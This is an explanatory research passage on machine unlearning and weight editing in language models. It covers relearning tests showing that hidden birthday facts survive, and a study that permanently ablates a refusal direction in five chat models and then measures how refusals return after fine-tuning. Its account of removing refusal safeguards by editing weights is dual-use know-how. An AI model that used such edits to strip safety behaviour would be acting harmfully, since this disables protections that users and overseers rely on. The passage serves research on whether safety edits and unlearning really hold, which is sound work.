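Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays for a test with a known answer. They first trained only the first half of the network on the birthdays, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, although the weights that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, so in this case the test correctly detected that the information was still there.

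A failure to recover the facts is harder to interpret. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, restoring access to some facts may not restore access to the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss information hidden this way.

Deeb and Roger also applied the ordinary unlearning methods to birthdays that the whole model had learned through fine-tuning, and two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far from chance. The same methods had failed to remove facts from pre-training. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, though they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. This is also a reason for caution about benchmarks with planted sequences, which may be easier to find or remove than anything the model learned in pre-training.

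Relearning shows that information survived somewhere in the model, but not where. To test a particular component, an experimenter could disable it, keep it disabled during retraining, and then test the model on related facts that were not in the retraining data. If the model recovers those facts and a never-trained control does not, the other components must have held enough information to recover them.

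### A behaviour can return while the edit remains

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining that restores a behaviour has undone its removal, using refusals of harmful requests. They found a refusal direction $d$ in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then applied the permanent form of direction ablation, reducing or removing what the attention and feed-forward output matrices write along $d$. Finally, they fine-tuned every weight on 262,144 examples of general instructions and answers, of which they estimate about 0.1%, or roughly 260, were refusals.

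| Model | Refusals before the edit | After the edit | Edited, then fine-tuned | Unedited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 79% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. To see whether fine-tuning had reversed it, Glass and colleagues measured how much of each matrix's original strength along $d$ had returned:

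$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means all of the strength has returned. In the runs in the table, $\rho$ averaged 0.010. Glass and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the edited models, and repeated both kinds of training after an edit that shortened the models' answers. Across all 20 runs, $\rho$ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. Reinforcement learning hardly restored refusals, with an average rate of 7%. $\rho$ did not reliably predict how much of the behaviour returned ($r=0.23$, $p=0.32$).

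Refusal therefore returned although the old weights did not. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models developed another route around the edit, but they did not trace one. The new route may use the same direction, since a small, selective repair could restore refusals while leaving almost all of the edit in place. Suppose a matrix originally writes along $d$ with a strength of 10 for a common feature and 0.2 for a feature that marks harmful requests. The edit sets both to zero, and fine-tuning restores only the 0.2. Then $\rho$ is only about 0.02, but the matrix writes as much along $d$ in response to the harmful-request feature as it did before the edit.

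Removing $d$ again after fine-tuning would help decide between these explanations. If refusals disappeared again, the recovered behaviour would still depend on $d$. If they continued, fine-tuning would have produced a mechanism that doesn't need $d$. Glass and colleagues expect the second result but did not run this test.

Their unedited models show that the fine-tuning data doesn't weaken refusal in models that already refuse, but they don't show how much of the recovery depended on what the edited models retained from earlier training. Measuring that would require giving the same 260 or so refusals to a comparable model that had never learned to refuse. If that model then refused as often as the retrained edited models, the recovery would be no evidence that the edited models had retained anything.
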